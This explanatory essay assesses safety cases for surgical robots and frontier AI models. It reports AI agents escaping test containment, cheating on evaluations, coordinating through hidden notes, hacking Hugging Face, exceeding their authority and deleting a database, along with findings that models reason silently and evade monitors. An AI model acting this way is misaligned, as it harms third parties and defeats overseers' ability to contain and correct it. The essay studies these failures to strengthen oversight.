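Later experiments have used more realistic conditions, but some reports of robot surgery are not about autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely (Shi, 2026, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*), and people did the clipping with conventional instruments. The operations therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a robot can choose what to cut.

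*ProCut* (2026) tested a robot that cuts tissue with electric current and updates its plan after every cut. In ten trials on real tissue, the robot fully succeeded in five, recovered from an error in two, and failed in three. Two of the failures occurred because it misread the camera image.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) let a trained AI remove the appendix from live rabbits. It completed three of four operations, including the cut with electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the robot before the AI could act, and a surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week. With only four attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 75%. Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy, because the surgeon told the AI when to move to each new stage. The program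 meant to make those decisions matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time.

Before operating, the researchers set several limits that the AI had to meet on recordings it had not seen. For example, its rate of wrongly switching on the current could not exceed 5%, and it was 1.9%. A 5% limit is loose for a tool that burns tissue, but the AI could not switch on the current alone. It had to signal for it twice in a row, the cutting instrument had to be closed, and the operator had to have enabled the current. These researchers put several independent protections around software they didn't fully trust, unlike AECL, which had removed many from the Therac-25.

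Yee and colleagues also found that developers' common practice of choosing the AI whose movements best match a surgeon's recorded movements would have selected one of the most dangerous versions. As they adjusted more of their image model, the match improved slightly, but in simulated operations the share of attempts with dangerous pressure at the point where the instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%.

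Simulation could make 600 trials practical. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video model to predict what the camera would show after each robot movement, then tested surgical AIs inside the predicted video. On simple stitching exercises, success rates in simulation closely followed those on a real robot. The evidence for gallbladder surgery is still preliminary. The gallbladder recordings used to train the simulator contained successes and recoveries but no complete failures, so the simulator may be poor at predicting what happens when an operation goes badly wrong. Zbinden and colleagues still consider tests on real robots essential before anyone relies on the results.

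Developers could test the most dangerous decision separately. They could run the robot's software on the view just before the cut in 600 recorded human operations and have experienced surgeons check which tube it selects. Nobody would be at risk, and one wrong choice would be enough to stop the project until engineers understood it. The recordings would have to include unusual anatomy and poor camera views, because that is when surgeons cut the wrong duct. The robot's movements would still need separate tests on living tissue, since it can select the right tube and then damage the one beside it.

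## How strong are the safety claims made for AI models and agents?

The developers of a surgical robot know which tube it has to cut, but companies that build general-purpose AI models know much less about how people will use them, or even what the models can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why older kinds of safety case don't transfer easily to AI. Developers discover a model's abilities after training, whereas aircraft engineers specify what an aircraft must do before they build it. AI developers often have no correct answers to compare a model's output with, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever people used before. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that have built products on it.

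### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three arguments a developer can make. The developer can argue that the model can't do the harm (inability), that it could but safeguards would stop it (control), or that it could but wouldn't try (trustworthiness).

| Argument | Usual evidence | What would refute it | How it weakens as models improve |
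|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Tests of dangerous skills, and trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help | One convincing demonstration that the model can do it | A new model may have the skill, or users may find better ways to draw it out of the old one |
| Control | Attacks on the safeguards by hired testers or other models | One route past all the safeguards | Stronger models find routes that weaker ones missed |
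| Trustworthiness | Behaviour in tests, the model's written reasoning, and records of its training | One serious attempt that nobody asked for | Models may recognise tests, and need to write down less of their reasoning |

Lee and colleagues use other names for the types of claim (capability-based, constraint-based and assertion-based) and expect real safety cases to mix them. Their list of evidence includes formal methods and explanations of how a model works inside, but nearly all the evidence in the cases below comes from running the model and observing what it did. The strength of those claims therefore depends on how likely the runs were to expose a problem.

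When a model gains a dangerous skill, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that skill, and must instead argue that the model is controlled or trustworthy. The argument can change in this way from one release to the next, even if the company still concludes that the model is safe to release.

### Getting 95% confidence from seven steps

Barrett and colleagues tried to assess how much confidence an inability argument deserves. Their example is an argument that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One branch is that the model wouldn't help attackers who use conventional methods, and another is that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. They applied the methods of Assurance 2.0, including the sum of doubts, to a small, seven-component fragment of the argument.

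For 95% confidence in the fragment, each of its seven components needed about 99.3% confidence. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, and if the components are independent, multiplying the seven confidences also gives about 95% (0.993⁷). With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment would be only 65% to 70%.

An engineer can raise confidence in a claim about a failure rate from 95% to 99.3% by running about two-thirds more tests. Few of the components here are claims about failure rates. No number of tests can establish that every realistic attacker would gain nothing from the model, because that depends on what people will think of later. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% confidence to be very hard to reach for such judgements, and harder still for a complete safety case. They add that several independent arguments for the same claim might do better than a single argument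 in which every step has to hold.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a less subjective way to estimate confidence in each component. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts, so the process is easy to repeat and leaves a record of the reasoning. But a panel of similar models may share a blind spot, and would then give the same wrong number every time.

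A developer can also make a weaker claim and support it better. Instead of claiming "no unacceptable cyber risk", which has no bound, it could claim that "the chance of more than $1 billion of damage is at most 1%". An assessor could at least begin to argue about that bound.

### Can a model help novices with dangerous biology?

Biology provides one of the better tests of an inability argument, because researchers have measured what people can do in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models, and both groups could use the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

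This is reassuring, but the trial was not a severe test of the claim that AI gives novices no substantial help. A trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time if AI had doubled the completion rate, and about two-thirds of the time if AI had tripled it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the results are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

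Under the FDA's old rule for diabetes drugs, which set an upper limit of 1.8, such a result would have required more data. At the completion rates in this trial, a study would need about 750 novices to meet that limit if the two groups did equally well, and about 2,000 to give a harmless model a 90% chance of passing. A study that large would be expensive, but a company would need one to claim "no substantial help" rather than just "no help that we could detect".

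The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, and several generations have followed. An inability claim covers a particular version, so the trial can't support such a claim about a model from late 2026.

Developers usually express inability claims through capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which they promise to add safeguards. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, so for known weapons it was relying on safeguards and no longer argued that the model was unable to help.

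In November, Anthropic judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt concerns the next model, so better tests of the current one would only partly address it. Suppose a company tests each model after training and finds them all below the threshold. If ability rises a little each time, the company will know it is getting close, but if ability jumps, it will find out only after it has trained a model above the threshold, when staff may already be using it.

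A company could protect itself by acting at a warning level well below the real threshold, just as the plant inspects its valve at 3.5 seconds when the claim allows four. The gap has to be larger than the biggest jump the company expects between tests. Nobody knows how large that jump will be, though past jumps on the same tests could give a first estimate. Testing unfinished models during training would make each jump smaller.

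### The environment that OpenAI had tested and validated

Control arguments can fail suddenly, as OpenAI discovered in the July 2026 incident that Kang and Kim cite. The company was measuring how well several models could break into software when agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the environment. But the agents' actions had contradicted that claim since May, according to the same account and a longer OpenAI technical report.

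| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the evaluation and the agents' notes | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
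| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the service, and responders find that somebody has taken control of it | OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a new route | Nobody stops them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI starts stopping the runs, and connects them with Hugging Face the next day |

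The claim that agents in this environment couldn't reach the internet was false by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A rule that any unapproved internet access stops all similar runs would have made such access a falsification condition for the claim. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to early signals. The leaders who handled the outage in July had not seen the agents' notes in May and did not grasp what the notes meant.

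The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but like any fix, they needed new evidence that they worked. The repaired environment failed after about a day.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test whose answers they believed they could find on other companies' computers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes came from those 198. Agents that can finish their work have little reason to look for a way out, so a thousand runs on easy tasks with no escape attempts would have been weak evidence that containment would hold on the unsolved ones.

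OpenAI had also left some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in this evaluation, and that its current monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results suggest that the safeguards help. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods for the investigation using what it learned from the incident. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it partly on the case it had studied, and a different kind of incident would be a much fairer test.

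Some of the harm was irreversible. Some agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face, and others copied private evaluation data to a public page. OpenAI could stop the agents and Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but neither could make sure that nobody had kept a copy.

### Did the incident cross a threshold?

The agents' success was also evidence against claims about what OpenAI's models could not do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". The company won't release a High model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

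At the time, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High capability for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) describes an argument over whether the incident had shown Critical capability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view was that to reach Critical, the models might have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system.

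OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The agents had found unknown flaws and used them without guidance. It is less clear whether they had done so across many systems and whether those systems were well protected, and a company under pressure could argue either way. A threshold of, for example, three named test systems would be cruder, but outsiders could see when a model had crossed it.

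On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this and made Astra the first model the company placed at that level.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first response on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the incident, it also began monitoring all training and evaluation with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written. This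 monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to pause the run.

The next real test came on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a chatbot outside its environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Detection met its target, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The shutdown was the easier of the two to test beforehand, since a developer can trigger a false alarm every week and see whether the run stops.

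OpenAI paused again until 1 October, this time stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. This is far better evidence than a log that shows no incidents, because the models were trying to break the environment's security and had succeeded against earlier versions, although a stronger model may still find more weaknesses.

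OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research job now stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The claim that a halt takes at most 35 seconds is unusually testable. If OpenAI ran 300 realistic drills and every halt took 35 seconds or less, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 halt in 100 would take longer. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, and under the August rules an hour could pass before staff had to give that order, unless something triggered an automatic stop. Even a 35-second halt would have been too slow for PocketOS, whose agent deleted the production database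 in nine seconds.

### OpenAI's new safety cases

On 28 September, between the second escape and the restart, OpenAI published guidelines for writing a safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

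The details address several criticisms of safety cases in other industries. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the Chinese journalist 卜, someone from outside the training team must look for holes in the argument, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

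The dissent report is close to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommended, and the rule about new flaws is a real falsification condition. If that rule had been in force in May and people had followed it, the first unapproved internet connection would have stopped the training. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the writer of the dissent report may hope for a promotion there. The guidelines make safety part of how the company judges the leaders responsible for a run. That may help, but NASA lost shuttles even though its managers' careers also depended on avoiding such losses.

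The rule would be easier to trust if OpenAI published how often it has led to a pause, because a company that trains models continuously and never pauses for a new flaw either has been lucky enough to find none or isn't applying the rule.

### Would the model try?

A trustworthiness argument has to cover what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to. Some developers now publish reports on sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model will deliberately undermine the company's work or escape its control.

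Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The two main reasons were that the model did not seem to have consistent dangerous goals and did not seem able to carry out complicated sabotage undetected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument.

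Only the first of those reasons is about trustworthiness. The second is an inability argument, which may not hold for a more capable model, even if that model is just as trustworthy. Readers of later reports should therefore check how much the conclusion still depends on the model's limited capabilities.

In August 2026, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to explain why it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said those safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. By late September, TechSpot had reported Anthropic's admission that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Making the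 decision depend on the safeguards holding is reasonable, but Anthropic has to say what would count as their failure, and an escape seems an obvious candidate.

OpenAI's investigation shows how training can damage a trustworthiness argument. During one run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, agents probed their surroundings more and more often for ways to cheat. The training may have reinforced this behaviour, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Unauthorised communication between agents rose too. Both rates would make good safety performance indicators because they were rising before anyone was harmed and OpenAI could measure them from its own records, although it calculated them only afterwards.

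Some agents read the shared notes, recognised an attack on a real company, and refused to take part. One declined publicly and took steps to stop a transfer of private data. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after taking a message posted by another agent as authorisation.

Good behaviour by most copies of a model isn't enough. About 700 agents took part in the attack. If each agent had independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all 700 would refuse would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The agents weren't independent, however, because one agent's discovery became available to the rest, and one agent's confidence overcame another's doubts. Tests that observe one agent at a time can't reveal these interactions, even if they are repeated many times.

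### When models stop writing down their reasoning

Many arguments about control and trustworthiness depend on a monitor being able to read a model's plans. Models often work through hard problems in writing before they answer, and a model that needs to write down a plan for sabotage gives people a chance to catch it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, has been measuring whether monitors can still read models' plans. Its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than expected.

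*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

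The tests used mathematics problems rather than plans for sabotage, and the researchers asked for the omissions. AISI gives no figures for how often models hide things in ordinary use. But the argument that a model would have to write its plan down needs a new limit on silent reasoning for each model. The argument was fairly strong when a model could manage at most six minutes of thought silently, and it is much weaker at 40 minutes.

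AISI also told models to escape from simulated environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested an early version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

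The 45% measures the strength of the control argument, because it shows what the monitor would do against a model that was trying to escape. The 64% is some evidence about trustworthiness, but refusing a direct instruction to escape is a fairly easy test to pass, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such instruction.

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The result therefore supports combining strong containment with monitoring, and counts against relying on a monitor to protect a weak environment.

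AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. This finding threatens the evidence for trustworthiness more than any other in the report. If models can tell when they are being tested, an untrustworthy model would be almost as likely to behave well as a trustworthy one, so by Mayo's standard the test shows very little. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats oversight as increasingly critical because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

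A model's written reasoning may be complete but untrue. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI's new monitors also examine actions and internal activity, so they should keep some of their value if the written reasoning becomes useless. OpenAI could now measure how much value they would keep by hiding the reasoning from them and counting how many known incidents they still catch.

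### Agents that go beyond their authority

Most people will never run a cyber evaluation, but they may let an agent edit files or send messages for them. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University reported that agents took actions beyond their authority in 19.2% of runs. If that rate applied to a user's own tasks, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such action in five tasks would be 66%.

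A measured rate of misbehaviour may well not apply to an operator's own workplace, because it depends on both the agent and its tasks. An agent that runs into an access restriction in every task will have far more chances to misbehave than one that summarises documents. The rate also counts reading one unnecessary file and deleting a database in the same total. An operator who wants a safety claim should test the agent on tasks from the operator's own workplace and count the runs in which it exceeded its authority in a way that nobody could undo.

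Companies have started to collect examples of agents misbehaving. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which its internal coding agents had misbehaved, using a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, an agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and began looking through other machines, and it tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, an agent whose commands kept hanging tried to end every process it could.

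The "low severity" judgement deserves some scrutiny, since the agent did no harm only because its attempt was blocked. PocketOS's agent did much the same thing, but its token worked. For a claim about what an agent would try, a blocked attempt should count the same as a successful one.

### Who checks the claims?

Until recently, outsiders mostly had to rely on what developers told them. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the July incident inside OpenAI for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to METR (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set those dates. METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so.

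That period contains most of the attack but leaves out the six weeks in which OpenAI saw evidence that its containment was inadequate and carried on. Someone assessing the company's safety claims would most want to examine those weeks. The investigators were asked what the agents did, and they answered that in 91 pages. OpenAI itself reported the missed warnings.

Longer arrangements followed. *An update on independent evaluators* describes how Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

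These terms are much better than a six-day visit, because an assessor who is present when a warning arrives can ask why the run is still going. The value of the terms depends on who sets the scope and how long findings can be delayed. A finding that a model isn't safe to release is of little use to the public if it appears after the release. The developer can also end the agreement, whereas nobody can dismiss a nuclear inspector in this way.

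Outside testers also face practical problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers under pressure from the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power. Testers also need safety claims for their own tests, because testing a dangerous model means operating it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, using internet access that AISI had given them. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations until it had tightened that access, added monitoring during the runs and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its work at the end of September.

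The law mainly requires developers to disclose safety information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The act protects employees who report dangers, and a developer that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an independent audit or the state's approval before release.

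The law also defines a critical incident fairly narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. An escape like July's might therefore not have to be reported, even though July's refuted an important safety claim. The state can still decide how to apply the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect its choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

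The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail and, in most cases, calls for independent outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

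Under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes what a model can do, or if connecting the model to new tools raises the risk. The second condition matters more for agents, because a model that could do little harm in a chat window may be able to delete a company's records once someone connects it to a database, even if the model itself hasn't changed.
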